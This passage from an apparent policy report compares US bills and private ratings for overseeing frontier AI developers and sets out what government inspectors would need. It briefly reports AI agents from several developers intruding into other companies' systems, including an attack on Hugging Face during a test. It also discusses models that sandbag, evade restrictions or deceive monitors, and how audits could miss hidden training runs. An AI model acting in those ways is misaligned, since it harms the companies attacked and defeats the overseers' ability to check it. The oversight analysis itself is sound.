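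The narrower ATOMIC Act, from Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, would have the Energy Department use its national laboratories to test whether models could produce sensitive nuclear information, evade their safeguards or behave deceptively. Companies that had invested at least $2 billion in AI over five years would have to provide secure access. KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks* describes a seven-year programme with yearly reports to Congress, but mentions no power to stop a release.

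An older U.S. Senate bill, S. 2938, is stricter than the FRONTIER Act. It would create a wider evaluation programme in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced system without meeting the programme's requirements. The fine would be at least $1 million a day, which is the maximum under the FRONTIER Act. After the Hugging Face attack, Rep. Lieu's office promoted a bill to require kill switches and give the federal government clear authority to shut down rogue models.

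### What Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed

Anthropic has drafted its own bill, which Politico obtained. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarises Politico's report. Evaluators under the Commerce Department would assess whether a model posed an imminent risk. The thresholds, at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, are close to those in the FRONTIER Act. Only a federal court in Washington could halt a model, and only at the Commerce Department's request.

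The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act at once and defend the decision afterwards, whereas Anthropic's draft would require the government to convince a judge first. That requirement protects a company from an arbitrary order, but it could also delay action by days when a model is already out of control. Truthout also objects that developers might pay the evaluators' salaries. Anthropic replied that the draft reflected policies it had advocated publicly since June and that Congress should act on them.

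OpenAI's blueprint would require an evaluation by the US centre for the most capable models. The centre could recommend changes but not block a release, and developers would have to publish its findings and their response. If the centre missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants assessors certified by the centre to examine developers periodically, including their internal use of highly capable models. It proposes that the centre's director report to the Commerce Secretary or another senior Cabinet official, which would at least make the line of responsibility public.

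### No resident inspectors and no scores

None of these proposals, as written or as news reports describe them, would station government officials permanently at a developer or require a scored review.

| Proposal | Who would check | How often | Strongest response to a bad result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yearly audits, with verifiers' reports at least every six months | Suspension for imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees, with a revision under way |
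| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Before release or after major changes | Release generally waits until the developer adopts recommendations | In House committees |
| ATOMIC Act | Energy Department laboratories | During a seven-year programme | Report to Congress | Introduced |
| S. 2938 | The Energy Department | Before deployment | Ban on deployment and daily fines | Introduced |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators under the Commerce Department | Not reported | Court order to halt a model | Draft |

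The FRONTIER Act comes closest to continuous inspection, because its verifiers would monitor very large developers all year. But the government would learn about those developers mostly from the verifiers' reports. The Under Secretary could demand an unredacted assessment and the evidence behind it, though the bill gives officials no general right to enter a developer's offices. The verifier would judge whether the developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. That judgment would not distinguish an excellent developer from an adequate one. Two competent verifiers could easily disagree, since they would need to estimate both the benefits and a probability of catastrophe that nobody knows how to measure.

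Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills in their present form before it adjourns. Bills not passed by early January lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats won control of both chambers of the new Congress in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build other AI systems.

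The bill's July text would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in areas such as audits and incident reports, which could stop Illinois from enforcing its annual audit requirement. Trahan's version would instead override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. If a federal law replaced state audits before the government had licensed enough verifiers, developers could face less outside scrutiny for a time.

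### Public examiners or private verifiers

Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than developers do, and that a rule may be out of date by the time an agency finishes writing it. Under their proposal, licensed verifiers could compete to find better methods, and the government would revoke the licences of those whose work failed. Fathom argues that this lets oversight keep up with the science because the law does not fix a single way of testing. In 2026, Connecticut passed a law for a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

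The US centre's $10 million budget and repeated changes of leadership strengthen the case for licensed private verifiers. A private body can pay more than the civil service and hire without waiting for Congress. But someone in government must be able to recognise good verification, or the licence will mean little. The FAA had this problem when it relied on Boeing's description of MCAS.

The usual objection is that developers would choose and pay their own examiners. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that a verifier will find it hard to keep high standards if they might lose it the next contract. Credit-rating agencies faced this temptation before 2008, when the banks selling mortgage securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. The gap between federal and state bank examiners shows how much the choice of examiner could matter,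 even though those banks could not choose which one examined them next.

The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to show that they are independent of the AI industry. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had assessed proved inadequately safe, but could keep it if it had identified the fault and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems, but it could also tempt them to protect themselves by recording every minor weakness. Developers would then have a list that did not separate serious problems from minor ones, like the one Silicon Valley Bank had.

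Other parts of the bill weaken those defences. The developer would still pick the verifier, and the bill does not limit how often it could switch, though later regulations might. A licensed verifier would also be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless its own wilful misconduct had caused death or serious injury. Few organisations might take on the work without that immunity, but it would leave loss of the licence as the main penalty for a careless verifier, and a rare catastrophe may not occur until years after the assessment.

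ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes starting with public examiners. One government team would test models. Another, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent teams for the largest banks, would examine each developer's safety practices. Of the main proposals, this second team comes closest to resident inspection, although ARI does not specify that it should work at the developer's site and does not propose a rating.

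Private verifiers would join later, and only for risks where the government had certified enough of them as competent. At first a developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government. In the final phase the government would assign a second verifier to each risk, so the developer's chosen verifier would never give the only opinion. Fees would pass through a public fund, no verifier could depend too heavily on one customer, and examiners would rotate. Throughout, only officials would decide whether a developer's safety framework was adequate.

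ARI expects the government to need help eventually because there will be too many examinations, not because officials will be less skilled. This is its main difference from Fathom. If the government can recruit a few dozen good examiners, ARI's plan is better because it avoids verifier-shopping while there are still few developers. If it cannot, examinations under the plan would look official but miss what matters, and the FRONTIER Act could do more, provided that someone other than the developer assigned the verifiers.

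### Insurance as an alternative

AI Frontiers favours requiring developers to buy liability insurance. Because an insurer would have to pay for the harm a model caused, it would have a financial reason to examine the developer carefully, charge more for dangerous practices and refuse to cover the worst companies. An insurer could lose a great deal of money by missing a fault, while a verifier may lose a client or a licence.

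The size and rarity of the harms make it difficult to rely on insurance. Suppose an insurer sells a developer $1 billion of cover and estimates a one-in-200 chance of a full payout each year. Its expected payout would be $5 million a year. If better monitoring halved the chance, the insurer could cut the premium by about $2.5 million, too little to change the plans of a company with billions in revenue. The insurer's loss would also be capped at $1 billion, so it would have no financial reason to distinguish between a model that might cause $1 billion of damage and one equally likely to cause $100 billion.

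The estimate of one in 200 would be close to a guess. Insurers price car accidents from millions of past claims, but they have no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Insurers could still help with smaller and more frequent harms, such as intrusions into other companies' systems, because claims would soon accumulate. American nuclear plants must carry insurance too, but the government has kept its own inspectors there, partly because the worst accident would cost far more than any insurer could pay.

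### Would an NRC for AI stall the industry?

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, has called for an AI agency like the NRC. Opponents can point to the record of nuclear construction. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they ordered no more for about three decades. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the expected cost. A comparable delay in AI would last longer than several generations of models, and foreign developers outside the agency's reach would keep working. Sacks made a milder version of this argument inside the administration in June, warning that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hold back innovation.

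Regulation was only one reason for the collapse. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast after 1973, interest rates rose, and many projects were badly managed. At Vogtle, most of the delay came after the NRC had issued the construction licence in 2012. Still, changing safety requirements made reactors slower and more expensive to build. A cautious agency also has little reason to hurry, because the public will blame it for an accident but rarely for the fact that a reactor was never built.

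The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses new reactors and inspects working ones. Resident inspectors mostly do the inspecting, which has not stopped plants from running. In 1980 American reactors produced less than 60 per cent of the electricity they could have generated at full power all year. Since the early 2000s the figure has usually been around 90 per cent, with resident inspectors at every plant. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that their presence paralyses a company, though it doesn't show that they made the plants more productive. Even before the cuts of 2026, a year's routine inspection took only about one person's working year at a plant with several hundred employees.

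An AI agency could therefore inspect developers without requiring them to get its permission for each new model. The danger is that inspection would turn into approval. A developer that knows its inspector is unhappy may wait for approval that no law requires. In 2026, American companies held back models to satisfy officials who had published no standard. A statute could reduce this risk by making inspectors record their objections as findings and by stating who may delay a model, for how long and on what grounds.

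Gottheimer's bill and OpenAI's blueprint use a simpler protection, letting the developer proceed if the government misses its deadline. That would prevent an indefinite delay, but it would also let a Congress or president opposed to the reviews end them in practice by giving the reviewers too little money to finish on time.

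## The grades private bodies already give AI companies

None of the proposals before Congress would give developers a score, but private organisations already do. They have no right to enter a company or demand its documents, so they base their grades on what companies publish or choose to tell them. Their scorecards are an informal trial of a government rating. The best known, the AI Safety Index, has now had four editions.

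### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine developers on 37 indicators of safety practice, grouped into six domains. The Institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI.

| Domain | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release |
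| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, user privacy, serious incidents |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | How a company's published plan identifies and treats risks |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure, protection of whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Reporting of incidents, positions on safety laws |

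The Institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies. The experts included Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Yi Zeng, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing. They graded only the domains that matched their expertise and decided for themselves how much each indicator should count.

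The Institute converts the letters to numbers on the scale American universities use, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domains with equal weight. A company with an A in five domains and an F in existential safety would score 20 ÷ 6, or about 3.3, which is a B+. Bank examiners can avoid this kind of result because they set a composite rating by judgement.

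### The grades of July 2026

| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ |
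| Z.ai | D− | 0.88 | F | C− | D− | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.87 | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D− | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D− | F | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D− |

Existential safety was the weakest domain. Reviewers found "no explicit safety strategy" even at the three leading companies. Those three scored above the rest mainly because they do more research and support outside researchers. In risk assessment, no company had run a human uplift trial on the models under review. Such a trial compares how well people can do a task, such as planning an attack, with and without a model's help.

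The letters make some small differences look large. The Institute appears to round scores down, so OpenAI's 2.28 becomes a C because a C+ starts at 2.3. Elsewhere the same report lists OpenAI's grade as a C+. xAI missed a D− by 0.05. If four reviewers graded each domain, xAI would have passed had one of them given it a C− instead of an F in a single domain. A regulator that attached penalties to an F would have to defend penalizing a company over a very small difference in score.

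### What changed between editions

Anthropic came top of the first edition with a C and Meta came last, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. This table compares the three editions since then. The summer 2025 grades come from TIME, except those for the two Chinese companies, which come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025).

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
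|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C | C |
| Meta | D | D | D+ |
| xAI | D | D | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D | D− |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F |

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the latest edition, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These were the biggest moves, and both coincided with a change in the survey evidence. The survey answers that the Future of Life Institute (2025) published for the winter edition include xAI's but not Meta's. In summer 2026, Meta answered and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, and it also lets a company supply facts that reviewers could not otherwise find. For example, Meta is one of two companies that shared details of their whistleblowing arrangements without publishing a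 full policy.

Meta had also published a fuller safety framework and tested its models more, while reviewers criticised xAI over reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to generate sexual images of minors on a large scale. The Institute had also changed its method by adding indicators for serious incidents and military use, both in the domain where xAI received an F. The published grades do not separate these causes, so readers cannot tell how much of either company's move came from safer or more dangerous behaviour.

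Anthropic's score presents the opposite problem. DIGIT gives its winter score as 2.67, and its score the following summer was almost the same. In between, Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Improvements elsewhere may have offset it, or some reviewers may have given it little weight. The panel had also gained a member. A reader who followed only the overall grade would have missed a change that the Institute presented as one of the year's main developments.

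Grades for Chinese companies are especially hard to interpret. The reviewers received a summary of Chinese law because companies there publish fewer voluntary commitments and respond more to official standards and drafts. This makes the comparison fairer in one respect, but the Institute says Z.ai's rating largely reflects its regulatory environment rather than its own leadership on safety.

### Disclosure and safety

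A grader without access often cannot tell whether a company has a poor safeguard or has said little about a good one, as the Institute acknowledges. The Institute also has to assume that companies' official reports are true, and companies disclose too little for it to assess how well they protect their models from theft. An on-site inspector could check the safeguards, the reports and the protections against theft.

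At least 12 of the 37 indicators directly concern what a company discloses, signs or says in public. These include all ten in the information-sharing domain, one of which is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe and controllable. A company could refuse to sign for reasons that have little to do with how carefully it tests its models. Information sharing was the best or joint-best domain for six of the nine companies, so the domain tends to raise the overall score.

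Even the domain meant to measure outcomes has this problem. Four of its nine indicators of current harm are benchmark results, and reviewers said passing those tests amounts to little more than "basic functionality". The Institute treats benchmark scores as a minimum and says the domain probably understates real harm.

Stanford University's Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the confusion by grading only disclosure. Stanford University (2025) reported that companies averaged 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's average. This score is not directly comparable with the B grades that the three leading developers received for information sharing. It covers a different group of companies, and Stanford's researchers were particularly concerned about secrecy over training data and environmental impact, neither of which is among the Institute's ten indicators.

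### A rubric from 2024

Researchers had considered many of these problems before the Index existed in its present form. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed seven criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks:

| Category | Criterion | Question for the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Would the plan keep risk acceptable if the company followed it? |
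| | Robustness | Does it allow for mistakes and surprises? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | Can the company do what it promises? |
| | Compliance | Is it likely to do so? |
| | Empowerment | Do the responsible staff have enough resources and independence? |
| Assurance | Transparency | Can outsiders understand the promises and the reasons for them? |
| | External scrutiny | Do third parties review the plan and how the company applies it? |

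Each criterion has between two and four indicators, 21 in all. An A means a plan fully satisfies the criterion and could improve only marginally. A C means it satisfies the core of the criterion but the effort falls just short of what the stakes require. An F means it fails completely. Alaga and his co-authors admit that graders may struggle to tell the middle grades apart.

They suggest three ways to apply the rubric. The cheapest is a survey, ideally of more than 20 independent experts. The second is a Delphi study, in which experts grade separately, read anonymous summaries of one another's reasons, discuss them in a workshop and then revise their grades. They can correct mistakes this way, but it takes longer, and some may follow the most prominent expert rather than the best argument. The third is an audit. Auditors would learn the most, because they could read confidential documents,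 interview staff and watch safety tests, but only if the company cooperated.

The Index's panel is most like the survey, but with fewer people. Alaga and colleagues suggest that graders report how much their scores vary. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, but it could publish the spread without identifying anyone. Its summary shows some disagreement about low-ranked companies that had disclosed almost nothing about governance. Some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers.

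The rubric paper advises against a single overall grade. A plan with an A for everything except credibility and robustness might have a respectable average but would probably not keep anyone safe. If graders want one number, the paper suggests multiplying the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance instead of averaging them. A plan that scores 3, 3 and 3 out of 4 has the same average as one that scores 4, 4 and 1, but the products are 27 and 16, so multiplying ranks the second plan lower for its weak area.

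The paper's sample formula also multiplies each score by a weight. The three weights would not work as intended, because they would change every company's result by the same factor and leave the ranking unchanged. To make one category matter more, graders would have to raise its score to a higher power.

### Two graders, one set of indicators

Later graders chose other criteria. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk, assessed 12 companies' plans against 65 weighted criteria. They calculated that a plan combining the best practice of every company would earn only about half the available marks, almost three times the median score.

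No single company can have scored higher than that combined plan, so each earned about half marks or less. In the Index seven months later, Anthropic received a B− for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Companies had updated their plans in the meantime, but much of the difference probably comes from the grading scales. SaferAI adds up points for specific practices, while the Index's reviewers each decide what deserves a B. Someone who saw only one of these results could judge the same plan very differently from someone who saw only the other.

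Agreement between the two would also be weak evidence that the grades are right, because the Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for this domain, although the Index's own reviewers decide its grades. For research on AI safety, the Institute relied partly on AI Lab Watch, a website that had last been updated in September 2025, and Institute staff had to add later work. Private grading depends on a few small organisations, any of which could stop at any time.

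### The graders' own interests

The Institute chooses the companies, the indicators, the evidence and the reviewers. Because developers do not choose who grades them, the grades avoid the main weakness of private verification. The Institute also says that it selected reviewers without conflicts of interest. But it campaigns for regulation, and The American Bazaar quotes the Institute's president, Max Tegmark, complaining that American AI companies are "less regulated than restaurants". Bad grades support that case, so a company could reasonably suspect the Institute of being too strict.

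According to the same article, Elon Musk supported the Institute in its early years. His company xAI still received an F, so his support does not appear to have made its grade more lenient.

According to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, the French company Mistral objected that the Institute's approach does not suit developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit, since a developer cannot monitor or withdraw a model once others have copies. But that also makes testing before release more important, and Mistral received an F for risk assessment. It had not answered the survey, despite what Tegmark described as many attempts to reach it.

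### Grades before the incidents of 2026

The Institute released its summer grades on 7 July 2026, the same month that OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI tied for the highest grade in risk assessment, and the Institute ranked it first in that domain because of the breadth of its tests and its work with outside testers. A reader could not have told from the grade that OpenAI's agents might carry out such an attack.

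The written comments were more useful than the grades. In 2025, OpenAI told the Institute that outsiders completed their safety tests only after its employees were already using a model widely. The 2026 report described internal use as largely unexamined across the industry and recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use began. The report identified the right area of concern, as inspectors' findings had at Silicon Valley Bank while its ratings remained satisfactory. But this falls short of a prediction, because the report made dozens of recommendations and the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

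Anthropic and Meta, whose models also intruded into other companies' systems, ranked first and fourth, so three of the top four developers had incidents of this kind. This doesn't show that the lower-ranked companies are safer. The leading companies have some of the most capable models, which can do more damage when something goes wrong, and companies that disclose more will tend to have both better grades and more known incidents.

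The Index was somewhat more informative about how OpenAI treats employees. Reviewers gave the company a C for governance and found that its record on whistleblowing did not match its policy. Three months later OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers. The facts of that dispute are still unsettled, so the dismissals are not proof that the reviewers were right.

### Whether companies respond

Some companies have done what the Index asked. In summer 2025 only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, which it did after news reports about its restrictive contracts. The Institute urged Anthropic to publish its own, and Anthropic had done so by summer 2026. The request may have helped, but Anthropic could have had other reasons. In winter 2025, Cumming welcomed the fact that five leading companies had taken part in the survey as a win for transparency (*AI Company Safety Practices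 Fall Short of Public Commitments*, 2025).

These improvements are easy to make, and the companies have made much less progress on harder questions. According to DIGIT, Anthropic lost credit in the winter edition for not running a human uplift trial, and the next edition reported no such trials at any company. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that no developer had scored above a D for existential safety in two consecutive editions. Tegmark told Fortune (2025) that reviewers found the lack of a plan "jarring". By the following summer, the best grade had risen only to a D+.

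Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if risks became too high. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the voluntary system as eroding before governments had set up a lasting alternative. If a bad grade brings little more than a day of unfavourable news, it is unlikely to outweigh a company's fear of falling behind a competitor.

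A company can also stop cooperating. When xAI declined to answer the 2026 survey, the Institute could mark it down for that and grade it on public information, but could not make it answer.

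## People, access and secrecy: what inspectors at an AI developer would need

Congress could give government inspectors the power to demand answers, which private graders lack, but that power would be of little use unless the inspectors had the expertise to understand the answers. They would also have to protect some of the industry's most valuable secrets while showing the public that they were doing their job.

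### The skills a team would need

An inspection team at a frontier developer would need four kinds of expertise:

- model evaluation, to test what a model can do and notice if it is underperforming on purpose
- security, to judge whether someone could steal a model or an AI agent could get around its restrictions
- training infrastructure, to find out which models the company is training and whether its records are complete
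- organisational safety, to see whether staff follow procedures, report problems and can delay a launch

Few people have more than one or two of the skills an inspection needs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that a lead auditor coordinate specialists from several organisations and take responsibility for the whole result. The US testing centre, CAISI, has some of these skills. Its six teams cover subjects such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and the security of AI agents, but none specialises in how a developer runs its organisation (NIST, *Careers at CAISI*).

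Organisational safety may be the easiest of the four to recruit for. Someone who has spent years inspecting nuclear plants or aircraft factories already knows how to tell whether people follow a procedure, and the NRC has recently lost hundreds of experienced staff. Other skills barely exist yet. In its *Expression of Interest*, the British government's AI Security Institute is looking for researchers who could help explain misbehaviour in AI agents that are more than a year away.

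### How many people, and at what cost

At the Federal Reserve's ratio of 15 to 20 staff for each of the largest banks, six developers would need 90 to 120 inspectors. The comparison is rough because a big bank has far more employees than an AI developer, but its systems change more slowly and its supervisors can rely on decades of accounting rules. Two resident inspectors at each developer, as at a nuclear plant, would total only 12, too few to cover the four kinds of expertise.

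An agency could divide its inspectors among several developers. With 105 people, for example, it could assign ten to each of six developers and keep 45 specialists for the resident inspectors to call in.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that a technical employee at the US centre costs about $350,000 a year, based on a salary of $195,200 plus benefits and other expenses. Its model adds one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, 10 per cent for overheads, then 18 per cent for contracts and computing. On these assumptions, 90 to 120 inspectors would cost about $45 million to $64 million a year, or $7.5 million to $10.6 million per developer.

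The US centre could not take on this work. Its regular budget of $10 million would pay for fewer than 30 people at $350,000 each, even if it spent nothing on computing. The Institute for Progress thinks the centre needs $84 million a year for the tasks the administration has already given it, which do not include resident inspection. Early in the debate over AI regulation, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues argued in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that no American agency was well placed or resourced to audit AI. The centre's yearly appropriation has since stayed at $10 million.

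Some in Congress want to spend more. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. Unless the centre and an inspectorate shared many staff, even $100 million would not cover both the centre's existing tasks and the inspectorate, which together would cost roughly $130 million to $150 million.

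### Pay, and why Britain has more people

The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* says federal pay reaches a maximum of about $250,000, a fraction of what companies offer even typical AI specialists. The British institute pays most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. The top figure is a base salary of £74,605 plus a technical allowance of £70,395, which lets the institute pay more than the civil service normally would.

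The British maximum roughly equals the salary in the Institute for Progress estimate, yet Britain has hired many more people. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in July 2026 the UK institute had more than three times the American centre's staff and almost six times its funding. The Associated Press's eight-to-one ratio probably leaves out a temporary loan to the American centre. In October the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

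Industry salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so the British institute has lower pay to compete with. It also offers researchers the chance to publish and to study models before release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers*, it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, whereas employees of the American centre must be US citizens. That rule excludes a large share of candidates because so many researchers in the field are foreign. Congress could relax the rule for work that needs no security clearance, although American export controls may still limit what a foreign inspector can see.

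Low pay only partly explains why the American centre is small. At the end of September 2026 none of its six teams was hiring, so even an expert willing to accept a government salary could not have joined. Transformer noted that recent safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American centre with none. The American centre may have found some that the companies did not mention, but the difference is what one would expect given the two budgets.

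### Secondments, special pay and fees

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that the centre should attract talented people for "tours of duty". The centre has also advertised guest-researcher posts in NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Short appointments suit technical work, because someone who left a research laboratory five years ago may know little about how companies train models now. They suit resident inspectors less well, because an inspector who leaves after two years has only just learned whom to ask.

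Borrowing staff from the developers would be a mistake for most purposes, because an engineer on loan from one company would learn its rivals' secrets and then return to that company. Universities, national laboratories and the British institute are safer places to borrow from. Former employees of developers are harder to avoid. They often own shares in the company they left, and may be unable to sell them quickly if the company is not publicly traded. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with such shares from leading an audit of that company but might let a recent employee answer a narrow technical question. A government inspectorate could adopt the same rule.

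For permanent staff, Congress could let the agency set its own salaries outside the general federal scale, as bank regulators do. Raising the salaries of 40 senior specialists from $195,200 to $400,000 each would add about $8 million a year. A developer might still pay them more, but the gap would be small enough for people who want to do public work. The agency would also have to use its power to set higher salaries, which the NRC has not done.

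Fees on developers could cover the whole cost. A company that only just qualified as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would have average revenue of about $1.7 billion a year, so an equal share of $10.6 million would take about 0.6 per cent of it. The OCC spends the fees it collects from banks without needing Congress to approve its budget each year. The NRC also charges fees, but Congress still sets its budget and can cut its inspectors, even though this saves taxpayers little. The OCC's arrangement would better protect an AI inspectorate from such cuts, but it would weaken Congress's control over the agency.

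### AI tools for the inspectors

Even 120 people could not read everything that developers' AI agents write. METR needed about $400,000 worth of computing to analyse the transcripts for one limited investigation at OpenAI. Under the Institute for Progress model, the inspectorate would have $3 million to $4.3 million a year for computing, enough for seven to eleven analyses of that size a year across all six companies. Searching agents' records continuously would require a much larger computing budget or a legal right to use the developer's machines.

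Inspectors would do better to buy their own computing than to use the developer's for free, which would save public money but let the company see what interested them. They should also occasionally plant known problems in the records to measure how many the tool finds. If it found 80 of 100, they would have a rough idea of how much it missed elsewhere, although real problems may be harder to spot than planted ones.

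### From a model's answers to its weights

An inspector would need more than one source to learn whether a developer would notice one of its AI agents misusing a password. Testing the model from outside would show whether it is capable of misusing one. The monitoring logs would show whether the system raised alerts, and a written procedure might require someone to read each alert within an hour. But if nobody on the night shift reads them, the inspector could learn that only from an employee.

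The table lists the main kinds of access, roughly from least to most sensitive. A reasoning trace is the text a model produces while working through a problem. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Access | What it can reveal | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, through an API | Dangerous abilities that tests can bring out | Little, unless the model is unreleased |
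| Logs and reasoning traces | What agents did, which alerts they set off, and near misses | Customers' data, and text that a rival could use to train its own model |
| Models without safeguards | What users could do if the safeguards failed | A tool that could help a criminal |
| Internal documents and meetings | Who made a decision, on what evidence, and whether they followed company policy | Launch plans, strategy and legal advice |
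| Staff interviews | Shortcuts and pressure that nobody wrote down | The employee, to retaliation |
| Training runs and weights | Undisclosed models, and whether the model that inspectors tested is the one in use | The company's most valuable asset |

Brundage and colleagues describe two ways in which inspectors with too little access can misjudge a company even if they are accurate about what they examined. They may examine only the best-known model, when the developer may also have research models, early versions for business partners, and internal tools with much wider permissions than the public product. They may also assume that a model will stay as it was when tested, although an engineer can change its risks by connecting a new tool or loosening a filter. Inspectors should therefore probably start by requesting a list of every model in use and what each is allowed to do, which the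 company would have to keep current.

Models without safeguards are especially useful to inspectors. Developers often keep "helpful-only" versions, which they have not trained to refuse dangerous requests. If a normal model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a tester cannot easily tell whether it has the skill to do so. Testing the helpful-only version can settle this, but a copy would also be valuable to an attacker, so inspectors should test it on the developer's own machines.

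If managers know that an inspector will attend a meeting, they may hold the real discussion elsewhere. Lawyers may also advise a company to withhold legal advice from inspectors, because sharing it with the government could let someone suing the company demand it too. Banking law lets a bank show such advice to its supervisor without losing the right to withhold it from others. An AI statute should do the same, because otherwise developers will have a good reason to send every awkward safety question to their lawyers to keep the answers from inspectors.

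### The difficulty of finding a hidden training run

To check whether a developer has disclosed all its models, inspectors could compare the computing power it owns or rents with the work it has reported. For example, a company with 100,000 AI chips could use up to 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. If its records account for 190 million, inspectors have to find out what happened to the other 26 million. Repairs and idle time might explain all of it. But training a model on 10,000 chips for 30 days takes 7.2 million chip-hours, so the gap could also include three undisclosed training runs of that size.

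Better records would shrink the gap, and inspectors could check the descriptions of a random sample of jobs. A company determined to deceive them could still mislabel a job or rent chips under another name. Brundage and colleagues say that such accounting is technically difficult and that less intensive audits will have to take the company's word.

### The AI Assurance Levels

An inspector with little access may reach the same favourable conclusion as one who has seen everything, so outsiders need to know how much access the inspector had. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit deserves.

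| Level | Length and access | What it could detect | What it could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months, with API access and limited internal information | Abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Hidden systems, and differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months, with sample logs, internal safety documents and staff interviews | Carelessness and selective reporting of test results | Problems outside the samples, and lasting concealment | $1 million or more |
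| AAL-3 | Years, with access to every model, decision and relevant employee | Most concealment and any major undisclosed training run | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

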